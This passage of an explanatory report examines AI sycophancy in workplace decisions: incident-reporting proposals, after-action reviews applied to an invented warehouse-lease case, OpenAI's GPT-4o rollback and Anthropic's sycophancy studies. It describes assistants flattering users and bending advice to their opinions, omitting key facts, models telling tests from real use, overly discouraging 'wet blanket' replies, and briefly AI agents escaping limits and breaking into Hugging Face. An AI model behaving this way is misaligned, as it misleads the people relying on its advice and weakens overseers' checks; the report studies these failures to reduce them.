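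They doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. American railroads have a close copy of it, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. AI has further disadvantages because developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs. The harm is also spread over every industry that uses the models, and companies as different as a warehouse operator and a hospital have no trade association in common.

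In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three reporting channels to deal with the spread of harm. Organizations would have to report certain incidents, anyone could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a channel of their own. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. CSET found that each channel is inadequate alone. American health care relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

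Nearly all reports of biased advice would probably come through the voluntary channel. The lease case falls below any legal threshold, and the public channel suits people who know that an AI affected them. The patient with the torn artery may not know this, but the hospital could report her case voluntarily if it discovers the assistant's part in it.

### Should near misses be mandatory?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organization GovAI, recommended that governments require developers to report near misses as well as harm. Under its proposals, governments would also require independent investigations of serious cases, specify what data developers must preserve, and check that developers make the fixes they promise. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would try out safe harbors, which are legal protections for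 those who come forward.

GovAI was thinking of AI agents, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. California officials said that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, which is a strong reason to lower it. Near misses also provide most of the information. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

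The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants to keep incident reporting separate from voluntary information sharing. It argues that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, and that a very broad legal duty to report could discourage companies from sharing them. The Forum has an interest in the outcome, since developers would bear the duty.

GovAI's argument is stronger for agents that escape their limits, because an escape is a distinct event that the developer's own records should show. The Forum's argument is stronger for biased advice, because a developer can't report that a director at another company nearly signed a bad lease. GovAI's proposals on preserving data and following up on fixes would help in both cases.

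No voluntary channel between developers currently fits these reports either. An agreement that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes its scope as limited to national security and public safety. That scope leaves out failures such as a model overpraising business plans.

### Liability, weak reports and private conversations

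Fear of being sued is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey of health-care workers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts couldn't obtain them.

A safe harbor would reduce that fear. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, for example, suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. But the protection could grow to cover liability for the harm itself. A patient whose kidneys failed should not lose her case because the hospital reported the incident. The rule in aviation offers a sensible limit. The law could bar courts from using the report but leave the chat, the medical notes and the doctor's testimony available to her lawyer. The hospital would gain a little less from reporting, but the patient would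 be no worse off than if it had not reported.

The distribution company has less to fear from reporting, because its lease harmed no one else. Embarrassment and the suspicion that a competitor will recognize the case may be greater obstacles.

Weak reports are a problem mostly for bodies that collect them from many places. If a thousand companies each forwarded all 51 of their reports, a national body would receive 51,000 a year, and fewer than three in ten would involve biased advice. Wei and Heim point to layered systems, in which a local body accepts almost anything and passes on only what others could learn from. The company could forward a case only after a replay confirmed that the user's opinion changed the advice. That would leave out some real cases, particularly where the model has since been retired, but the national body would receive about 14 strong reports from each company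 instead of 51 mixed ones. NASA's analysts similarly sort every report and choose only some for full analysis.

Developers often can't see the conversations they need. In the 2025 account that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and that this had made the faults harder to investigate. These limits protect people like the doctor's patient, and weakening them to find biased advice would do more harm than good. A company can submit a conversation itself, but the director's conversation contains her employer's growth forecast and perhaps its customers' names.

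The company could write a substitute plan for an imaginary distributor with the same seasonal pattern, check that the assistant still leaves out overflow space when the user favors a lease, and send the developer the plan with the number of replies on each side. The developer could then reproduce the fault without seeing anything confidential. Writing the plan might take a day, and sometimes the fault will disappear because it depended on a detail the company removed.

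When companies download an open model and run it on their own computers, the developer may see none of its failures. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model, and that someone should make reporting cheaper. They also point out that no standards yet exist for AI incident reports. Until there are standards, two companies that find the same fault in the same model may describe it so differently that nobody connects their reports.

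## Running an after-action review of a decision made with AI advice

After a report or a flag gives the company a case to examine, someone has to work out why the assistant left out overflow space and why the director signed without noticing the omission. Soldiers and medical teams use after-action reviews to answer similar questions about their own work, and experiments suggest that the reviews help. The method needs changes to suit AI advice. Reviewers of a lease often know how it turned out, which can distort their judgment, and they can't interview the assistant as they would a colleague.

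### How the US Army runs a review

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the method to two earlier practices. During the Second World War, the historian S. L. A. Marshall couldn't reconstruct the order of events in a battle from official records, so he interviewed the soldiers as a group right after the fighting. He and his colleagues held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone. The other practice, an example of what to avoid, was the senior umpire's lecture to the troops on their mistakes after a training exercise. Umpires decided the winner partly by judging the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, so soldiers often doubted the verdict and resented the criticism.

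In the 1970s the Army found a better way to tell who had hit whom. Each soldier had a number on his helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. In early trials, soldiers began meeting on their own to work out what had happened. The Army's researchers developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s by combining this kind of evidence with Marshall's group interviews.

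The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides a review into four parts. The group goes over what it meant to do, establishes what it did, decides what went well or badly, and works out how to do the task differently next time. The group also names who will make each change. A review takes a platoon about 30 to 45 minutes, and a squad can hold one on the spot after a fight, using pinecones to represent its members. The Army has since issued a new circular, which still covers planning, preparing, conducting and following up a review, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

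A facilitator runs the discussion but lets the group draw the conclusions. Under the guide, facilitators should avoid yes-or-no questions because open ones are less likely to put soldiers on the defensive. Anyone may disagree with anyone else, regardless of rank. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force also explains his plan. At the end, the facilitator leaves so the soldiers can talk in private.

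According to the guide, a review is "not a critique." Participants focus on what went wrong, not on who was responsible, and if they must refer to someone, they use the person's position ("the platoon leader") instead of their name. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) defines debriefs as nonpunitive, which rules out performance appraisals. It cites research showing that people share less information when they expect punishment. Using job titles wouldn't conceal anyone's identity at the distribution company, so its written promise about promotions should cover these reviews too.

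Facilitating a review well is hard. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, observed 40 reviews at an Army training center in Louisiana. Some were nearly perfect, but even many of the best facilitators gave too much information and turned the discussion into a lecture, sometimes because they had brought prepared slides. The company's facilitator will bring a table of replay results and may be tempted to lecture from it.

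### How much reviews help, and with what

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 people or teams. Those who held reviews performed better than those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large effects. The paper describes the main result as an improvement of about 25 percent, but that number matches a change in rank, not a 25 percent increase in output or reduction in mistakes. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th.

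Keiser and Arthur (2020) found a larger average effect, 0.79, in a larger analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, which combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. That average covers satisfaction and confidence as well as performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. More confidence is a doubtful benefit here, since the director was already overconfident when she signed.

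Most of the evidence comes from training. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples used simulated tasks, and 28 were medical. QIC-WD lists studies of pediatricians practicing on a simulated newborn and soldiers on navigation missions, but also of manufacturing teams reviewing their daily production and students of business decision-making. People in such studies can usually see how they did and try again soon, whereas the director may not lease another warehouse for years.

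The effect was only a little smaller in the six samples from real work, at 0.56. But many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random, so some groups might have improved anyway. Studies that relied on someone's ratings of performance found much larger effects (1.07) than those with objective measures (0.58), so the lower figure is safer for planning. The typical study also included about three reviews of 18 minutes each, so a company that reviews one lease once shouldn't expect the same benefit.

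The two analyses differ on facilitators. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 for reviews with a facilitator and 0.25 for reviews without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews, and that these reviews worked particularly well with an objective record, such as a video. The company could probably do without a professional facilitator if it has a good record. It still needs someone who didn't take part in the decision, because the director's own staff may hesitate to question her.

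Keiser and Arthur found that objective records consistently made reviews more effective. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between reviews that used video or other electronic aids and reviews that didn't, though only six samples lacked these aids. A saved chat gives the company an exact record of the advice, but reviewers depend on what the director wrote down at the time to know what she thought of it.

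### A version for game-playing AI

In 2021, researchers at Oregon State University adapted the method for people who are judging an AI. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, had them assess a program that played a strategy game built with the software of *StarCraft II*. In each round, two sides choose which military units to produce and where to send them. The assessment has seven steps:

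1. Define the rules of the assessment.
2. Explain what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. Ask the assessor what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. Show those rounds and ask what happened.
5. Ask why it happened, then show the AI's own explanation.
6. Ask whether the assessor would let the AI make these decisions, and what they would change.
7. Review what the assessor has learned from the whole game.

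The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 every three rounds.

The first study followed 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. Many said the steps kept their thinking organized. One student found them unhelpful, having already understood the AI's behavior from experience with similar games. The second study compared two types of explanation. One gave only the values the AI assigned to its possible moves, and the other also showed what the AI predicted would happen next. People who saw the predictions could catch those that turned out wrong.

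Both studies were qualitative, and all participants followed the steps, so the studies can't show that people judge an AI better with the method than without it. The program also chose moves itself rather than advising a person who then decided.

This matters most at step 5. The game program's explanation came from the tree of possible moves it searched when choosing one. The company's assistant has no such tree, so if reviewers ask why it left out overflow space, it will write a plausible answer that may have little to do with how it produced the original reply. Replaying the question is a better way to find the cause. Step 3 carries over easily, though, and is the most useful part of the method for the lease, because an assessor who has already written down what should happen can't later claim to have expected something else.

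### What people see once they know the result

If the new building stands half empty, the ten-week pattern will look like the most important fact in the plan, though it was a column of monthly figures in an appendix when the director wrote the plan. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports an experiment on this kind of hindsight bias. When people were told how an event had turned out, that outcome seemed more likely to them and they changed their view of which facts were relevant, whether or not what they were told was true.

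FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public list of replications, records one successful replication of that experiment and two failed ones. The successful replication included a study with 890 participants. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Reviewers may therefore be less prone to hindsight bias than people often assume.

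The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. In the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates judged medical decisions and gambles that other people had made. They rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and found the same bias.

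Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the result should not have affected their ratings. Reviewers at the company are in a different position. The director may have known about problems that she didn't write down, and a bad result is weak evidence that she ignored one. Say that reviewers think there's a 50 percent chance that she decided badly. They expect 60 percent of bad leases to leave a building half empty, and 30 percent of good ones. After learning that hers is half empty, they should put the chance that she decided badly at:

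(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67 percent

The result should therefore move them somewhat, but nowhere near certainty. The more complete the record, the less it should move them.

A long wait for the result can also lead people to correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play six rounds of a naval game. Each player commanded five aircraft and took advice from two AI systems, one for defense and one for attack. Players made up to seven decisions in a game and saw their final score only at the end.

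Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defense. Sending aircraft to defend late and gradually worked best, but the defense adviser favored sending several at once as soon as the enemy appeared. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack, against the attack adviser's usual recommendation. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players struggled to tell which adviser's recommendations needed adjusting.

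They inferred this from what the players changed. A player who lost might have held back aircraft out of caution, without blaming the attack adviser. Even so, the company could make a similar mistake. By the time it learns how full the building is, the director will have had advice from the landlord, a lawyer and her own staff as well as the assistant. The company could ban the chatbot because that is easy and looks decisive, whether or not the chatbot had much to do with the lease.

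### A review in which the result comes last

The company can limit these distortions by showing reviewers the evidence in stages. The sequence below is a proposal, though research or long practice supports some of its parts.

| Stage | What reviewers see | What they write down | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The evidence, the plan, the initial leaning and then the chat, but not the result | Separate ratings of the advice and the decision, from 1 to 7 | Experiments on outcome bias, with other kinds of decisions |
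| 2. Replay | How often the advice changed with the user's opinion | How likely it is that the opinion changed this reply | Tests of AI models; using them in a review is a proposal |
| 3. Discussion | Accounts from the people involved | Causes, each with a level of confidence | Two meta-analyses, mostly of training; the confidence levels are a proposal |
| 4. Result | How the decision turned out | Any change to a rating, and the new fact that justifies it | Proposal |
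| 5. Follow-up | The agreed findings | Who will change what, and by when | Army practice |

Two reviewers complete the first two stages separately, before they talk to each other or to anyone involved. Otherwise the more senior reviewer may influence the other's judgment. The facilitator prepares the files and removes anything that reveals the outcome, such as a later email about empty shelves.

If the company starts the review within a few weeks of the signing, there is no result to hide, because nobody knows yet how full the building will be. The team can finish the first three stages then, act on its findings, and return to the fourth on the date the director set for checking the result. If a case comes to light only after something has gone wrong, the company needs reviewers from another site who haven't heard about it. A small company may have no such people and would have to hire someone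 or accept that the reviewers know the result.

The company can also use the ratings to check the reviewers. Replay results may change their opinion of the advice, but shouldn't change their opinion of the decision, because the director didn't have those results when she signed. After stage 4, a reviewer who lowers the decision's rating has to name a fact that was missing from the record. "It didn't work" isn't enough. After 20 reviews, the company can compare how much the decision ratings changed, on average, after good and bad results. If they rose by half a point after good results and fell by a point and a half after bad ones, and hardly anyone named a new fact, the reviewers are letting results sway them.

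Some of the cases must be decisions that turned out well. If the company reviewed only failures, reviewers could guess the outcome from being asked to review the decision, and they would have nothing to compare the failures with. Suppose the assistant left out the best alternative in six of ten decisions that went wrong. If it also did so in six of ten that went right, the omissions probably don't explain the failures, though they'd still be worth correcting because the company can't count on being lucky. If it did so in only one of the ten successes, the omissions are a plausible cause, but ten cases of each kind are too few to settle the matter.

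The company could review 12 decisions a year. It would choose six because of a report, a flag or a bad result, and draw the other six at random from decisions that turned out well or that nobody has questioned. Each case would take nine person-hours, with two reviewers reading for two hours each and five people meeting for one hour. That adds up to 108 person-hours a year, plus the replays.

A much larger program would probably become paperwork. AOKM's *After Action Reviews*, an Army fact sheet, quotes the management writer Peter Senge, who blamed most corporate failures with the method on people reducing it to "a sterile technique." The company has some freedom to keep its reviews simple, since Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured reviews worked better in the military but looser ones did about as well in health care. The order of the stages matters more than the forms, because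 nobody can forget a result once they know it.

### Reviewing the warehouse lease

The director submits her form three weeks after signing the lease, and the company holds its review three weeks later, before the building opens. One reviewer runs a depot in another region and has rented overflow space before, and the other works in purchasing. The facilitator comes from human resources, which has no stake in the lease or the assistant. She has told everyone in writing that nothing from the review will go into anyone's appraisal.

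Each reviewer, working alone, finds the monthly volumes in the plan's appendix, so the assistant had the data. The depot manager rates the advice 2 out of 7 and the decision 4, noting that the seasonal pattern was "worth checking." The purchasing manager rates the advice 4, because the two suggestions about the moving schedule were useful, and the decision 5.

They then open the replay results. 19 of 30 replies favored the lease when the director said she was about to sign, and 4 of 30 when she gave no opinion. The purchasing manager lowers the rating of the advice to 2. Neither reviewer changes the rating of the decision.

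The director, a finance analyst and the IT manager who looks after the assistant join them for the discussion. The facilitator has five questions:

- What did you want the new building to do for the company?
- What happened between the first draft of the plan and the signing?
- What did you take from the assistant's reply?
- Who knew something that would have mattered, and when could they have raised it?
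- What should we do differently with the next plan of this size?

The director wanted to stop turning away orders in autumn, a narrower aim than filling a second warehouse. She says she ignored the compliment about her forecast, but when the assistant raised no objection, she assumed the plan had no serious problem. The finance analyst had noticed the ten-week pattern in the spring but never saw the plan. The IT manager mentions that the system prompt includes the sentence "Be encouraging and help colleagues move their plans forward." A predecessor added it after staff complained that the assistant was negative.

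Nobody knew about that sentence when the company ran its replay, so the company asks the assistant 60 more questions with the sentence removed. The assistant now favors the lease in 10 of 30 replies when the director says she is about to sign, and in 3 of 30 when she gives no opinion. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the case.) Removing the sentence lowered support for the lease by 30 percentage points when she stated her view (95 percent interval, 6 to 54). Without the sentence, her opinion still raised support by 23 points (95 percent interval, 3 to 43). Both the company's instruction and the model itself seem to have contributed, but the company can't yet tell which contributed more.

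The group writes its findings in a table. "High" confidence means the group expects to be right at least nine times in ten, "moderate" means six to nine times in ten, and "low" means the evidence hardly favors either answer.

| Where the cause lies | Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It sides with the user even without the instruction to encourage | 10 of 30 replies against 3 of 30 | Moderate |
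| Prompt | The company's instruction made this worse | 19 of 30 replies against 10 of 30 | Moderate |
| Person | The director took a lack of objections as a sign that the plan was sound | Her recorded reason, and a rise in confidence from 70 to 90 percent | High |
| Decision process | Nobody outside operations had to read the plan before she signed | The approval rules and the analyst's account | High |
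| Effect on the decision | A balanced reply would have stopped her from signing | She was leaning toward the lease, but had never considered overflow space | Low |

The intervals for the first two findings exclude zero, but each comes close enough that the group doesn't call its confidence high. More runs would narrow the intervals, and each takes only a few minutes to score, which is little effort for a decision about a five-year lease. The company could also have changed the director's message instead of the system prompt. If she had asked for the strongest case against the lease, she might well have got it, but she had no particular reason to ask.

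For the last finding, the group had to choose what to compare the reply with. Without an assistant, the director would probably have signed, since she was already 70 percent sure. With a balanced reply, she would have read about overflow space for the first time, and nobody can say what she would have done next. The group recorded its uncertainty and moved on, because the finding about the approval rules didn't depend on the answer. The finance analyst could have raised the seasonal pattern whatever the assistant wrote.

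For the same reason, the group shouldn't stop at changing the approval rules. A finance check would protect large leases, but the assistant would keep encouraging weak plans that are too small for finance to review. Telling the director to be more careful would achieve even less, because other managers at the company would probably have read the reply as she did.

A year after the building opens, the team meets for the fourth stage. The building has been nearly full for 11 weeks and about 40 percent full for the rest of the year. The depot manager wants to lower the decision's rating from 4 to 2, arguing that the seasonal pattern was obvious. The facilitator produces the note from stage 1, in which the manager called the pattern "worth checking." No new fact has emerged, so the rating stays at 4. The team is now more confident that overflow space would have been better, but it has learned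 nothing more about whether the assistant followed the director's opinion.

Every line of the table would be the same if a competitor had closed and its customers had filled the building. In that case, the company would have been much less willing to hold the meeting, so it should set the date when the director signs.

### Using an AI to run the review

An AI could do some of this work, such as turning emails and chats into a timeline, taking notes, or putting the facilitator's questions to each person separately. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser covered 91 studies and found that technology mostly helped people carry out the task under review or gave them feedback on it. An AI that leads the discussion or writes the findings would have a much larger role than helping with the task or giving feedback.

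A model that helps with the review could also agree with the reviewers, just as the assistant agreed with the director. A facilitator who types "we think the director relied too much on the chatbot, please draft our findings" will probably get a fluent account of the director's overreliance that mentions the system prompt only near the end. As with log screening, a model from another developer is less likely to share the original assistant's weaknesses.

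The company can test for this with the same method it used on the lease. It gives the AI the full record and asks for the main cause 40 times, saying in 20 of them that the team suspects the director and in the other 20 that it suspects the assistant. If the AI names the director 16 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, its answer depends mostly on whom the team says it suspects. The AI may still be good at timelines, which people can check against the emails. Whatever the result, the reviewers should write their own ratings before they read anything the AI has produced.

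An AI that can search company files could also reveal the result to the reviewers before they have judged anything. For example, it might find the warehouse's weekly figures and mention in a summary for stage 1 that the building "ultimately proved too large." The facilitator should give the AI only the files that the reviewers may see, and read its summaries before passing them on.

Limiting the AI to asking questions would be safer, since a question like "What did you expect to happen at this point?" gives it little chance to take sides. Even then, someone should read the questions first, because one like "Why didn't you check the seasonal figures?" implies that the director was at fault.

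## Correcting the fault and checking the correction

The review of the lease traced the biased advice to a sentence in the company's own system prompt and to a tendency in the model that remained without that sentence. The company can delete the sentence in a minute, but only the developer can retrain the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they found undue agreement in their models and tried to reduce it.

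### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users more. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behavior to an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

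OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check." A simplified example with invented scores shows how that can happen. A balanced reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on predicted user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w, the totals are:

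balanced = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The two replies score the same when w is 0.4. The balanced reply scores higher at a weight of 0.3, by 0.74 to 0.69, and the flattering reply scores higher at 0.5, by 0.75 to 0.70. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favors, even though the primary signal still rates the balanced one higher.

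Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to exploit the easiest one. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, which is how thumbs-up data is collected.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could have reached many of them.

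### Why the tests favored the update

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before launch.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | They focused mostly on malicious users |
| A/B test, which gives some users the new version | Users seemed to like it | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |
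| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off | OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and gave their doubts less weight than the numbers |

The A/B test was the check least able to catch this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data, then used the same kind of data to help decide whether it had improved. If training had taught the model to please people at the expense of good advice, that would have looked like success in the test. Users can rate a more accurate assistant lower, so a company that wants to detect undue agreement needs a measure that doesn't depend on approval.

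OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to the testers. Their unease probably looked less decisive at the time than it does in hindsight. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about half of those updates, blocking every launch that worries testers would block half of the good ones.

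OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's safety tests, reports sycophancy measurements from before launch and from early live use. OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a fall of 64 percent. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

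This A/B test was better suited to the problem because it measured sycophancy itself. Its live results also roughly match the results on fixed messages, which is reassuring because a model can improve on a test without improving in use. But OpenAI reported only the relative change in live use. A fall of 69 percent would leave sycophancy in about 3 percent of replies if it had started at 10 percent, and in about 12 percent if it had started at 40. And if the same grader, or a very similar one, produced both the training reward and the test results, neither would reflect any form of sycophancy it failed to detect.

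Outsiders have little data of their own for checking such figures. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) makes this complaint about chatbots in general and points to only a few public reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI has also begun testing new models on recent conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had the model write a new final reply to each of a set of conversations with identifying details removed, then labeled the results automatically. It ran a similar check before releasing GPT-5.5. OpenAI described these checks as a way to estimate how often a model produces disallowed content, but they would also work for undue agreement. Real conversations contain hints and long histories that someone writing test questions might not think of.

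Some users disliked GPT-5, which was less agreeable than GPT-4o. Surge AI, which used paid evaluators to compare the two models, describes complaints that GPT-5 was "stiff and robotic" next to its predecessor. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that even people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the company withdrew it from ChatGPT only in February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. People who stayed with GPT-4o until then did not benefit from the correction.

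### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began by sampling 1 million real conversations from March and April 2026 and keeping about 639,000 from different users. Software picked out 37,657 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

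The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that topic produced the most cases. Relationship conversations made up 12 percent of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09).

Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9 percent of the others. Anthropic treats pushback as one reason for the high rate in relationship advice, where 21 percent of users pushed back, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. But if pushback has the same effect on every subject, that difference explains only about half a percentage point:

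(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5

The gap between the relationship rate and the overall rate was 16 points, so most of it must have another cause, unless pushback is much more effective in relationship conversations. One-sided accounts are a likely cause, since Anthropic found Claude agreeing that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

The researchers turned the patterns they found into invented scenarios for training. In some, the user criticizes Claude's first assessment, and in others the user gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behavior.

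The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. They gave each new model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and asked it to continue. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and its rate was also lower across personal guidance as a whole.

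In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because many other things changed between the two models and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios. It also couldn't see what users did afterward or whom they would have asked instead, though 22 percent mentioned other sources of support. It suggests interviewing people later to find out.

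The test conversations came from people who had pressed a feedback button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The operations director had no reason to press one, so the test would probably not include a conversation like hers.

### Later Claude models

Later tests suggest that Anthropic has continued to reduce sycophancy, with some side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than its earlier models, but less warm and more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5.

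The September results come from about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model probed Mythos 5.1 and another judged its behavior. The judge gave separate scores for sycophancy (excessive praise, agreement or contrition) and "important omissions" (failures to mention facts the user would clearly want to know). Sycophancy fell, but omissions stayed at about the same level as in other recent models. An assistant built on Mythos 5.1 might therefore leave out the compliment on the director's growth forecast and still not mention overflow space.

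A good test result may also overstate how well a model behaves in use. Anthropic found that tests can largely be told apart from real conversations by Sonnet 5's internal activity, although this has had only modest effects on the model's behavior so far. Anthropic's September report also lists very long conversations and unrealistic scenarios among the blind spots in its testing.

### What a deployer can change

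The distribution company controls its system prompt, the way managers put questions to the assistant, and who else reads a plan.

The company has already deleted the instruction to be encouraging. Adding an instruction against flattery may help less than it expects. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence their answers, sycophancy fell moderately, but the instruction sometimes backfired. Having models consider the opposite assumption reduced sycophancy to nearly zero while leaving them responsive to evidence. The plain instruction also demanded a one-word answer, which may have made it less effective, and a business plan is harder to assess than a yes-or-no question. Still, the company could similarly tell its assistant to work out what it would advise someone who preferred the opposite choice, and to explain any difference.

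An instruction can also push a model too far the other way. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the eight models they tested tended to give way under sustained pressure in longer conversations. When told to put accuracy first, the models held to the facts but became cold and dismissed what the user had shared. *Beacon* (2025) recommends identifying a model's most common failure, writing an instruction against it and measuring again. That is sensible, but one of its example instructions, to "ignore all user sentiment," seems likely to produce the same coldness.

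The company should compare any new wording with a neutral prompt, as *SyPS* (2026) does, because an instruction can sound strict but change very little. OpenAI has also found that system prompts affect a model's replies less than further training does. In the lease case, the director's opinion still raised support for the lease by 23 points after the company removed its sentence.

Managers can reduce the remaining effect by asking without revealing which option they prefer. In the invented replay, this cut support for the lease from 63 to 13 percent. The company could provide a short template with spaces for the options, the raw figures, the priorities and the question "Which would you choose, and what would change your mind?" It would have no space for the name of the person who proposed the plan or for a sentence ending in "right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined the effect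 of that kind of ending across 106 models.

A template can't help if the attached plan argues for the lease or the assistant remembers who proposed it. If the director wants the assistant to consider her reasoning, she can add it in a second message, after the assistant has made a recommendation. The assistant might then change its answer to agree with her, but the record will contain both answers, so a reviewer can check whether her reasons justified the change.

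Asking for the strongest case against the lease might also have brought up overflow space. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. But an assistant will usually find objections when asked. If it finds four for every plan, finding four for this one is no evidence that the plan is bad. The director should ask for the cases for and against the lease in separate chats and check the facts behind the main arguments.

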